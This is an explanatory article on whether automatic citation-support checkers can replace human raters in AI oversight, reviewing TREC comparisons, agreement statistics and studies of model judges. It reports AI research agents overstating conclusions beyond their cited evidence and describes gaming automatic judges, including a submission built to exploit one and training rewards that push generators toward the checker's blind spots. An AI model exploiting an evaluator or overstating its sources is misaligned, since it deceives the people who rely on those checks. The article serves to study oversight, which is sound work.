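# Whether automatic support checkers can replace human evidence checking in AI oversight

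## What evidence checking involves, and what replacing people would mean

AI systems that answer questions or write research reports commonly cite sources for their statements. Evidence checking means establishing whether the cited text supports the statement. Crowd workers, trained assessors and subject experts did this work first, and researchers now give much of it to language models. It matters for AI oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people, because a citation is one of the few parts of an answer that someone can inspect without knowing the subject as well as the system does. People disagree about how much of the checking a model can take over, especially when the supervised system is highly capable. Some would replace human raters outright, some would keep human judgment as the standard, and some would send people only the cases where the model is unsure.

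### From an answer to a label

In an invented example, a generator (the AI system whose citations need checking) answers a question about a heart drug: "The drug is a daily tablet. It cut deaths by 30% in patients over 65." A citation after the second sentence leads to a report of a trial in adults aged 40 to 85. The relevant passage gives only one result, that deaths were 30% lower among patients on the drug than among patients on placebo.

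Evidence checking starts with splitting the answer into claims, single statements that can each be checked without the rest of the answer. For example, "It cut deaths" becomes "The drug cut deaths by 30% in patients over 65", because "it" has no meaning outside the answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) includes this step in its definition of attribution. The paper gives the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check until the sentence names George Harrison and the album whose release fixes the date.

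A sentence can be split into more or fewer facts. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checking model of the same name, breaks one sentence about airlines into four facts. It also cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Fine splitting adds work, and it can also hide errors. If someone split the drug claim into "the drug cut deaths by 30%" and "the trial included patients over 65", the passage would support both halves, and the check would miss the error.

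The next step is to pair each claim with its cited passage, and conventions differ here too. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. Under the wider rule, the trial report would also have to support "the drug is a daily tablet", which it may never mention.

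A judge, either a human rater or a support checker, then labels the pair. A support checker is a model that reads the claim and the passage and gives a verdict. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used three labels for a large comparison of human and model judges at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation program of the US standards institute NIST. Full support means that the passage backs all the information in the sentence, partial support means that it backs some, and no support means that it backs none. Their instructions suggest asking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the statement, a test that goes back to Rashkin and colleagues.

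The passage supports only part of the drug claim. It backs the fall in deaths and its size, but it gives no separate figure for older patients, and theirs can't be worked out from the overall figure. Suppose each group had 1,000 patients with the same mix of ages. On placebo, 100 died, 40 of them younger patients and 60 over 65. On the drug, 70 died, 16 of them younger patients and 54 over 65. Deaths fell by 30% overall, but by 60% among younger patients and only 10% among those over 65. The passage is as consistent with these numbers as with a 30% fall at every age. The right label is therefore partial support, although a strict rater might choose "no support", reasoning that the part about older patients is the whole point of the claim.

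### Support, truth and quotation

A passage supports a claim if, read by itself, it gives sufficient grounds for the claim. This is different from the claim being true. If a second trial, in older patients only, had found a fall of exactly 30%, the drug claim would be true, but its citation would still support it only in part. The claim "deaths in the trial were 30% lower on the drug" has full support from the passage even if the investigators invented their data. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy and source quality out of their definition, to be measured separately. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored faithfulness to the source separately from the suitability of the source. Among 761,495 citations from ten search-based systems, 30.6% distorted their sources and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the question, such as a personal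 blog for a medical query. The systems most faithful to their sources tended to choose worse ones.

Whether a quotation is accurate is a third question, because the answer about the drug could have quoted the trial report word for word and still applied it to the wrong patients. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and support separately on 222 synthetic clinical questions, with treatment guidelines as the sources. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Typically the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" but quoted a sentence about aspirin that gave no starting date. A few failures concerned the patient group, as when a recommendation for people with diabetes became one for everybody. Most of the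 missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Claude had read, and when a model searched them, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The 37.1% therefore mainly reflects how much of the evidence the reader was shown, rather than how much Claude made up.

A working link proves less than a quotation does. Onweller and colleagues scored each citation separately on whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it backs the specific facts. The drug citation would pass on the link and the topic but fail on the facts. Leading models scored above 94% on links and above 80% on topic, but between 39% and 77% on the facts. They call the last score "Fact Check", but it measures support, because it compares the claim with the cited page.

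### Three kinds of checker

An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It takes a passage and a claim and outputs a number. In the widely used AutoAIS, which has 11 billion parameters, this number is the probability the model assigns to the answer "1", meaning that the claim follows. Many of these classifiers accept only about 512 words at a time, so Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, had to cut long web pages into chunks before testing them. They also found that partial support is harder to detect than full support. AutoAIS scored a randomly chosen fully supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one about 93% of the time, but this fell to 74% when the supported claim was only partially supported.

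Small fine-tuned checkers are trained specifically for this task. One of them, MiniCheck, has 770 million parameters. Its developers had GPT-4 write documents that support a claim only if the reader combines two sentences, then produced versions without one of the two, to train the model to detect missing support. MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and returns a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as "supported". There is no middle label, and the drug claim should come out as unsupported. On its developers' benchmark, MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. These checkers overlap with the entailment classifiers, since MiniCheck's training data also included entailment examples.

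The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose model. GPT-4o, the judge in the TREC study, received written instructions, one statement and one passage, and returned one of the three labels without an explanation. In other set-ups, the model also gives reasons or a confidence figure, or is run several times and the majority verdict is used. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already compared prompting large models with fine-tuning smaller ones, and both methods are still in use.

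### Measuring a checker

To test a checker, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, careful human judgments that they treat as the right answers. Suppose they have 100 pairs of claim and passage, and count partial support as "not supported":

| | Checker approves | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: supported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Gold label: not supported | 6 | 14 | 20 |

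The six approvals of bad citations are false acceptances, a rate of 30% across the 20 bad citations. The four rejections of good citations are false alarms, a rate of 5% across the 80 good ones. Approving the drug claim would be a false acceptance.

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. Here it is 76 plus 14 out of 100, or 90%. This rate makes the checker look better at finding bad citations than it is, because most of the citations are good. A program that approved every citation would agree with the gold labels 80% of the time but find none of the bad ones.

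Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The gold labels approve 80% of cases and the checker approves 82%, so two judges approving at random at those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 69.2% of cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.68. The program that approves everything gets 0, and a perfect checker gets 1. In the clinical study, two human annotators who co-wrote the paper reached a kappa of 0.853 with each other on 70 cases, and the model judge reached 0.858 and 0.810 with them.

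All these figures depend on the gold labels being right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16% of the examples were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, enough to change which models ranked highest.

Confidence is a number that a checker attaches to a verdict as its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. If a checker gives 50 verdicts at a confidence of 0.9, 45 should be right; if only 40 are, the checker is overconfident by ten percentage points. But good calibration is not enough to find mistakes. The checker in the table is right 90 times in 100, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0.9 to every verdict, but those numbers would not show which ten verdicts are wrong.

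### Five jobs that a checker might take over

"Replacing people" can mean using a checker for any of at least five jobs: estimating how often a system's citations support its claims, ranking systems, supplying a training reward, judging individual cases, or defining what counts as support. A checker can be good enough for one job but not another, and someone may reasonably favor replacing people in only some of these jobs.

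A checker that misjudges some citations can still estimate the overall rate well, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The checker in the table approves 82% of citations when the true share is 80%. A human-labeled sample can remove the remaining gap by measuring the checker's error rates. If the checker approves 95% of good citations and 30% of bad ones, then the true share p satisfies 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.82, which gives p = 0.80. The correction works only while the two error rates stay the same on the new material. Seo, Jeong and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to estimate rates. They compared it with human annotators on samples of 200 items, found kappas between 0.788 and 0.879, and then had it label the whole collection. Estimates still depend heavily on the set-up. Onweller and colleagues reported 39–77%, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial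 LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another automatic test that put commercial research systems at 78–94%, with different systems and a different procedure.

Ranking systems requires even less of a checker, since one that is too generous to every system equally doesn't change their order. TREC gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence (such as the drug claim) and one sentence without a citation scores 1.5 out of 2 on its citations and 1.5 out of 3 on its sentences. GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same label in only 56% of cases when the humans worked from scratch. Yet their rankings of the 45 submissions had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, which means that, ties aside, they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues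 (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern a year later with the open model GPT-OSS 120B, with close agreement on whole systems and more scatter on individual questions.

When a checker's score is used as a training reward, training pushes the generator to produce output that scores higher, so error rates measured beforehand may no longer hold. For example, if the six false acceptances in the table all involved a wrong patient group, training could produce more claims with that error. Some researchers avoid training on a checker's verdicts. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses MiniCheck and a similar small model only for scoring.

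When a checker rules on single cases, each error matters, however good its average accuracy. Six of the 82 citations that the checker approved are bad, and the other 76 don't help a reader who relies on the claim about older patients. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024), MiniCheck picks out individual sentences for other models to criticize and rewrite, so they never review a sentence that it wrongly approves. Escalation, passing a case from the checker to a person, also makes most sense when ruling on single cases. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes this as the eventual aim for a related task, judging whether documents are relevant to a search, with models deciding the cases where they are confident and people deciding the rest.

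Defining support comes before the other tasks, because somebody has to decide what the labels mean. Even careful people draw the line in different places. In one test in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), all nine disagreements between two sets of reference labels concerned answers labeled partially supported in one set and supported in the other. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object to the usual definition itself. They point out that a science-fiction film script may well support a statement about inertia, but a physics book would be a better citation. Their human raters therefore considered the other available sources when scoring citations from 1 to 5.

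A definition based on single pairs also works poorly for conclusions drawn from many documents. Suppose the answer had cited the trial to conclude that the drug "saves lives in heart disease", but another document that the answer also cited reported no benefit. The conclusion might pass the check against the trial and still be too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They looked for it by collecting evidence for and against each conclusion from all the documents that a report cites. In every combination of seven systems and four sets of questions, a model judge rated at least 22% of the conclusions as materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed.

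## The case for replacing human raters

Hired raters are slow and expensive, so they see only a small sample of what AI systems produce. Even on that sample, they get tired, skip lines and contradict one another. Automatic checkers now agree with human raters about as often as the raters agree among themselves, at least in some tests. If that holds, another human opinion would add little that a model couldn't supply, and the model can read every citation.

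### What human checking costs

TREC's organizers could not afford to have people check all the evidence in 2024. Research groups submitted 146 sets of answers, in which each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. The budget covered human judging of 45 sets on 36 questions. Even for those, Thakur and colleagues explain, the judges read only the first passage each sentence cited.

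Bigger collections are too large for people to check. Seo, Jeong and colleagues had a model label 761,495 citations. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 12,700 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Video takes longer to check, because the supporting remark could be anywhere in a long recording. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. Two people labeled 203 of the claims, fewer than 2%, while three models labeled all 11,943 from transcripts, titles and descriptions.

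Support checkers can be very small models. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to score each claim in an answer against a reference text, so that a filter could delete low-scoring claims. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters matched or beat general-purpose models with billions. They report that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 100 times as much computation as the classifier, but their own estimates (1.44 × 10¹³ operations against 4.9 × 10¹¹) give a ratio of about 29. Either way, a verdict from the classifier costs very little compared with paying a person for a minute's work. However, the "right answers" in this test came from another model, GPT-5 nano, whose labels Chen and colleagues had compared with human ones.

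### The TREC 2024 comparison

The TREC 2024 study tested whether automatic verdicts on support are good enough to be useful. GPT-4o and NIST's human judges labeled the same 10,907 pairs of sentence and passage, choosing from three labels. For 22 of the 36 questions, the judges worked from scratch and chose the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own and chose the same one on 72% of 4,165 pairs.

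For the judgments made from scratch, the labels divided as follows, in percent of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: full support | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Human: partial support | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Human: no support | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the humans, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with their 35%. Most of the disagreement involved the middle label, and one judge saw full support where the other saw none in only 7.4% of pairs. Still, 56% agreement is not high. Two judges who picked labels at random at these rates would agree on about 34% of pairs, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33.

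GPT-4o and the human raters agreed much more closely on the ranking of whole systems. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025), the conference version of the study, reports Kendall's tau for each condition. When the humans worked from scratch, tau was 0.88 for scores per citation and 0.89 for scores per sentence. When they had seen GPT-4o's labels, it was 0.79 and 0.82. For single answers to single questions, tau from scratch was only 0.47 per citation and 0.54 per sentence. GPT-4o alone would therefore have produced nearly the same ranking of systems, but it is a much weaker guide to any particular answer.

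To see who was right when GPT-4o and the first human disagreed, Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements from each question, 537 in all, and had an independent judge label them from scratch. Where the first human had also worked from scratch, the judge chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and the first human's 31% of the time (kappa −0.03, where a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce). Where the first human had seen GPT-4o's label, the judge chose GPT-4o's label 52% of the time (kappa 0.27) and the first human's 37% of the time (kappa 0.07).

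This is the study's most useful result for anyone who wants to replace raters, because it suggests that much of the 44% disagreement came from human error. If we assume the independent judge would have endorsed every label on which GPT-4o and the first human agreed, GPT-4o was right on about 78% of all the from-scratch pairs (56% plus about half of the remaining 44%), and the first human on about 70%.

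The mistakes fit this reading. Human judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge chose "no support" for an answer saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the cited passage gave those ages. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew. One rated a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported, although the passage didn't mention Styles. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists, sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the claim.

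However, the first two judges had disagreed on all 537 re-judged pairs, so the independent judge could agree with at most one of them on each pair. This lowers both kappas, which can be compared with each other but not with kappas from ordinary samples. The independent judge was also a single person with their own tendencies, and rated half of the pairs as fully supported. GPT-4o had rated about half as partially supported, and the first human judges had found no support in 47%. Another model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly (kappa 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs), but both models could have been right, or they could have shared the same tendencies.

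More importantly, the study didn't have two people label each pair in an ordinary sample of the TREC pairs. It therefore can't show whether GPT-4o agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, and the case for replacement usually depends on that comparison. The study also checked only the first citation in each sentence, so a sentence that needed two passages together would have looked only partly supported.

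The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures come from different questions, which may not have been equally hard, and the humans in the second condition had already seen GPT-4o's label. Pairs that GPT-4o called partially supported and the humans called unsupported fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while pairs that both called partially supported rose from 11.9% to 18.7%. Seeing the label may have made people look again and find text they would have missed, or they may have just deferred to it. They didn't always defer, since they still found no support in about 13% of the pairs that GPT-4o had called fully supported, the same share as before. Showing the label to a random half of the judges on the same pairs would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, 56% is the better estimate of how often a person and GPT-4o agree when they judge independently.

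### Graders that search the web

An earlier form of the argument concerned whether claims were true. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It splits a long answer into single facts, rewrites each to make sense alone, drops those irrelevant to the question, and searches the web to check whether the results support the rest. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025).

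Findeis and colleagues found something similar with a tool modeled on SAFE. They generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair, so the right choice didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Three non-expert annotators then said which answer was better. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of their verdicts, they chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time, compared with about 81% for the best automatic judges with web search. With ties included, the annotators picked the right answer in about 63% of cases. But the automatic judges' scores depended heavily on their instructions. Without search, GPT-4o scored 63% with a short prompt and 78% with a more elaborate one.

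Findeis and colleagues suggest that fatigue and time limits may explain the human errors. They also cite research in which an answer's assertiveness skewed people's perception of how many factual errors it contained. This matters for supervising highly capable systems, because a system that writes more persuasively may be harder for a hurried person to check even if its error rate stays the same. TREC similarly warned in its instructions that answers might read fluently and still contain small inaccuracies.

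OpenAI used this kind of argument to justify a measurement in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and evaluation report published with the model. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims it had extracted, and their assessments matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Using this grader, OpenAI reported that the share of claims containing an error was 65% smaller for GPT-5's reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3.

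This validation is thin. The card doesn't report the number of claims or the share that people judged false. Without that share, 75% is hard to interpret, because even a program that approves every claim scores well when most claims are true. People assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the exercise couldn't reveal any that the grader had missed. Both OpenAI and the TREC researchers inspected only the disagreements, so they missed any case where the person and the model made the same mistake.

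Later system cards don't make the comparison easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, which are a different sample from typical prompts. In the card's section on disallowed content, OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behavior, but considers them a useful signal of direction. It also cautions against comparing scores across cards, partly because the graders change. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that its system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the evaluations.

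SAFE and the GPT-5 grader both search the web to judge whether a claim is true, which is a broader task than judging whether a given source supports it. A person and a grader may disagree simply because they found different web pages. A model also gains an advantage by continuing to search, but this matters less when the evidence is one short passage. OpenAI's 75% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would check citations.

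### Newer checkers on support

Three more recent studies come closer to the comparison that TREC lacked. In each, two people labeled some of the same claims, which gives a human benchmark for the checker. The first is the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, where the evidence was short quotations from treatment guidelines, and the second is the video audit. The third, *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presents a system that drafts legal answers and then audits each claim against its cited source.

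| Study | Claims people labeled | Agreement between two people | Agreement of checker with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: clinical quotations, three labels | 70 | 91.4% (kappa 0.853) | 91.4% and 88.6% (kappa 0.858 and 0.810) |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello: video search, supported or not | 203, in samples of 102 and 101 | 87.8%, on 49 claims | Gemini 3 Flash 90.2% and 95.0%; GPT-5.2 82.4% and 94.1%; Grok 4.1 Fast 80.4% and 90.1% |
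| Qian and colleagues: legal answers, four labels | 148 | 88.5% (kappa 0.846) | 45.8% (kappa 0.275) |

The clinical result is about as good as advocates of replacement could hope for. The checker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with each annotator roughly as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Both annotators accepted all 30 of the sampled pairs that it had called fully supported. It erred by being too strict, finding fault with four claims that one annotator considered fully supported and six that the other did. It was much stricter than GPT-4o was at TREC. But 30 pairs are too few to rule out occasional false acceptances. Even if one approval in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no wrong ones about 4% of the time.

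In the video audit, Gemini 3 Flash agreed more with each of the two annotators than the annotators agreed with each other, although the comparison is loose because the samples differed. Of the 46 claims that the second annotator considered unsupported, Gemini missed none, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok missed seven. However, the two annotators were compared on only 49 claims, and the researchers used Gemini's verdicts to balance supported and unsupported claims in both samples. Across the full collection, the share of claims flagged ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the checker.

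The legal study goes against the trend. Two law-trained annotators agreed with each other almost as well as the clinical pair, but the checker agreed with them on fewer than half of the labels. Qian and colleagues point out that it does better when it only has to flag problem claims. If its three negative labels (partial, unsupported and miscited) all count as flags, 80% of its flags were justified and it caught 87.5% of the claims that deserved one. These rates cover only the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, so they leave out the 17 that people found hardest to settle.

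Even as an alarm, the checker is less useful than those rates suggest. They imply 77 correct flags, 19 false alarms, 11 misses and 24 correct approvals. The checker therefore flagged 19 of the 43 properly supported claims. Of the 35 claims it approved, 11 were bad, or nearly a third, compared with none of the 30 approved in the clinical study. Its F1, the standard summary score that combines the share of flags that were justified with the share of bad claims caught, was 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.80 a program would have scored by flagging every claim in this sample.

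The two checkers did different jobs, which may explain part of the gap. The clinical checker compared a sentence with a short quotation. The legal checker had to decide whether a cited rule or clause backed a step in an argument and, if not, whether the claim was unsupported or the citation was to the wrong rule. The legal checker was also a fairly small open model, Nemotron-Cascade-2, which had also drafted the answers. A stronger model might do better. But the legal result could not have been predicted from the clinical study alone, so a checker needs validating on each new kind of material.

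### Does human disagreement make people dispensable?

A checker passes the test if it agrees with each human rater as often as two raters agree with each other. Passing doesn't prove that the checker can replace the raters, because agreement rates don't show how mistakes are distributed.

If two raters are each right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%. A checker that is also right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, agrees with each of them 82% of the time too, so this test can't distinguish it from another rater. A majority vote of three such raters is right on 97% of cases, because two of them are rarely wrong on the same case. But three runs of the checker may be no better than one if every run is wrong on the same kind of claim. A tired person misses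 an occasional line, whereas a model that can't tell police from security specialists will probably make that mistake wherever the distinction comes up.

Real raters can make the same mistakes, because confident writing can mislead several of them at once and some passages are hard for everyone. Voting therefore improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. The example also shows that a checker could be useful as an additional vote, since its mistakes may differ from theirs. This is a reason to add the checker, but it justifies dropping the raters only if their votes cost more than they are worth.

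If raters disagree because they are careless, using more careful raters is one remedy. The clinical and legal annotators reached kappas of about 0.85 with each other, which shows that people can judge support consistently. However, the clinical annotators co-wrote the paper and the legal annotators collaborated on the project, so they may have shared an understanding of the labels that hired raters would lack. Checking thousands of citations this way would be expensive, so the objection that human raters are inconsistent is partly an objection to the cost of careful work.

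An automatic checker doesn't resolve disagreement among raters when the label is unclear. Reasonable people can differ over whether a missing detail makes support partial, and a model that always applies the same reading will be more consistent than they are without being more correct. Consistency may be enough to rank systems, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular claim needs to know which reading of "support" the checker applies.

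The evidence for replacement also depends on people. At TREC, GPT-4o looked better than the first human judges when both were compared with another person's verdicts, and OpenAI trusted its grader over its raters after inspecting the disagreements by hand. Both results are evidence against relying on hurried raters who read each pair once, but both required careful human judgment. An advocate of replacement can reply that careful people are needed only to validate the checker, which can then work alone. How long it can do so depends on how quickly the material it checks changes. A new generator may make mistakes that were rare or absent in the validation sample, and then somebody has to repeat the comparison.

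## The case for keeping human judgment as the standard

Some researchers think careful human judgment should remain the standard even after a checker has been tested and put to use. In their view, a checker's verdicts can be trusted only because of human gold labels, and only for the kind of material that people have labeled. The checker may still read nearly every citation, but if it reports that 4% are unsupported, that figure means little until someone has measured how often it wrongly approves or rejects similar citations.

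### Answer keys in search research

This position comes from research on search engines. To score a search engine, researchers need a list of the documents relevant to each query, which people have traditionally compiled by reading the documents. Relevance is a broader judgment than support because it depends on what would help the person searching. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) set out the main objections to letting a model compile the list: models are not people, nobody had shown that their judgments were grounded in reality, and the evaluation could become circular if the search engines used the same kind of model.

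In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST but was giving a personal view, added an argument about measurement. A test scores a system by comparing its output with an answer key, so the system loses points wherever it is right and the key is wrong. No system can therefore score higher than the key. If a model wrote the key, a newer and better model will tend to score below the model that wrote it, because it can only improve on the key by disagreeing with it.

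The same reasoning applies to citations. At TREC, GPT-4o failed to distinguish police from security specialists. If its judgments were the standard, a generator that made this distinction correctly would score no higher for it, and the scores would never reveal the problem.

Soboroff accepts that human keys have a ceiling too, because assessors make mistakes and a second assessor scored against the first would get less than full marks. One objection is that the ceiling depends on how many mistakes the key contains, whoever made them, so a model that errs less than hired assessors would write a better key. Soboroff answers that developers would then build that model into their search engines, and the key could not detect any improvement on it. The argument is therefore strongest when the systems under test can use the same model as the judge. Soboroff makes an exception for a model that knows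 more than those systems, for example from training on human judgments of the same queries.

An earlier experiment shows what can go wrong when people don't write the answer key. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues replaced TREC's human judgments with a random sample of the documents that the competing systems had retrieved. The best systems then looked as bad as the worst. Two other researchers later explained that the random key favored documents many systems had found, so typical systems scored well. The best systems scored poorly because they found good documents that the others had missed.

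### The dispute over TREC 2024

Clarke and Dietz (2024) wrote *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* in response to Upadhyay and colleagues, who had compared human and automatic relevance judgments for TREC 2024's search task and concluded that the automatic ones could replace the human ones. The two sets of judgments ranked the 75 entries in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. TREC's support study reported similar figures for its own rankings.

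Clarke and Dietz objected that weak entries inflate this number, because any judge can tell them from strong ones. Among the top 20 entries, tau fell to 0.51, so human and model judgments put roughly one pair in four in a different order. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need the ranking to be right at the top. However, people had judged only 27 queries, and the top entries are close together, so two groups of human assessors might also have ranked them differently. A second human panel would show how much of the drop is due to the model.

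Clarke and Dietz's other evidence is harder to dismiss. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had submitted an entry designed to exploit automatic judging. It collected documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them mainly by the model's preferences. The entry came fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every entrant using the official automatic judge to reorder its results. The reordered results were better by human standards, so the judge was useful as a component, but its scores no longer measured their quality reliably. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the automatic judge and only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges.

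Clarke and Dietz conclude from this that a gold standard has to come from people, since only people can say whether information is useful in practice. Most replies since then have looked for ways to divide the work between people and models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends using models to reduce human assessors' work rather than replace them, and treats a model's judgments as a noisy and possibly biased signal. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that models are often more self-consistent than people, but describes human judgments as the reference for validating those of models.

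Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), who come from both sides of the debate, explicitly sought a middle ground in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They describe 13 ways in which model judges can mislead researchers and suggest safeguards, such as comparing individual labels as well as rankings. They cite a chatbot study in which automatic measures ranked whole systems exactly as people did, but their correlation with people's individual judgments ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. They also warn that researchers usually validate a judge on older systems and then rely on it for newer ones that may differ greatly.

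### How a useless checker can agree 95% of the time

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 citations and 50 of them fail to support their claims. A checker that approves every citation agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. A second checker catches 30 of the 50 bad citations but also rejects 40 good ones, so it agrees with the gold labels on 940 cases, or 94%. Only the second checker is worth using, but its agreement rate is slightly lower.

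The problem grows as generators improve, because a checker that approves everything is right more often when fewer citations are bad. Validating a checker also takes more human labeling. At a 5% failure rate, a random sample of 200 citations contains only about ten bad ones. If the checker catches eight of those ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. Having people label suspicious citations would give a larger sample of failures, but if the checker selects those citations, the sample will lack the bad ones it approves.

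A better test reports two rates. Recall here is the share of good citations that the checker approves, and specificity is the share of bad citations that it rejects. Low recall means many false alarms, and low specificity means many false acceptances. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for five checkers on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people have compared with passages from research papers. The test used 137 supported pairs and 71 unsupported pairs, 208 in total. The last column below follows from those counts.

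| Checker | Good citations approved (recall) | Bad citations rejected (specificity) | Agreement with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% | 77% |
| The checker built into OpenScholar, a research assistant | 50% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 62% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% | 52% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 25% | 97% | 50% |
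| *Approving everything* | *100%* | *0%* | *66%* |

The strict checkers let few bad citations through, but they reject at least half of the good ones, and DeBERTa-NLI rejects three-quarters of them. AttrScore-3B instead approves nearly half of the bad citations. Four of the five checkers match the gold labels less often than a program that approves every citation.

Much of the difference between the checkers comes from where each one sets its threshold for accepting a citation. When Goo and colleagues compared the underlying scores of three of them, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI, each scored a randomly chosen good citation above a randomly chosen bad one between 87% and 90% of the time, so they separate good from bad about equally well. The prompt can shift the threshold too. On a separate set of 802 pairs, a different prompt raised AttrScore-3B's specificity from 48% to 72% and lowered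 its recall from 94% to 87%. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) had found much the same with GPT-3.5 in *AttributionBench*, where stricter prompts mostly replaced false acceptances with false alarms. Someone has to decide which trade-off is worthwhile, and they need gold labels to measure how many errors of each kind a change adds or removes.

### Five checkers, one set of answers

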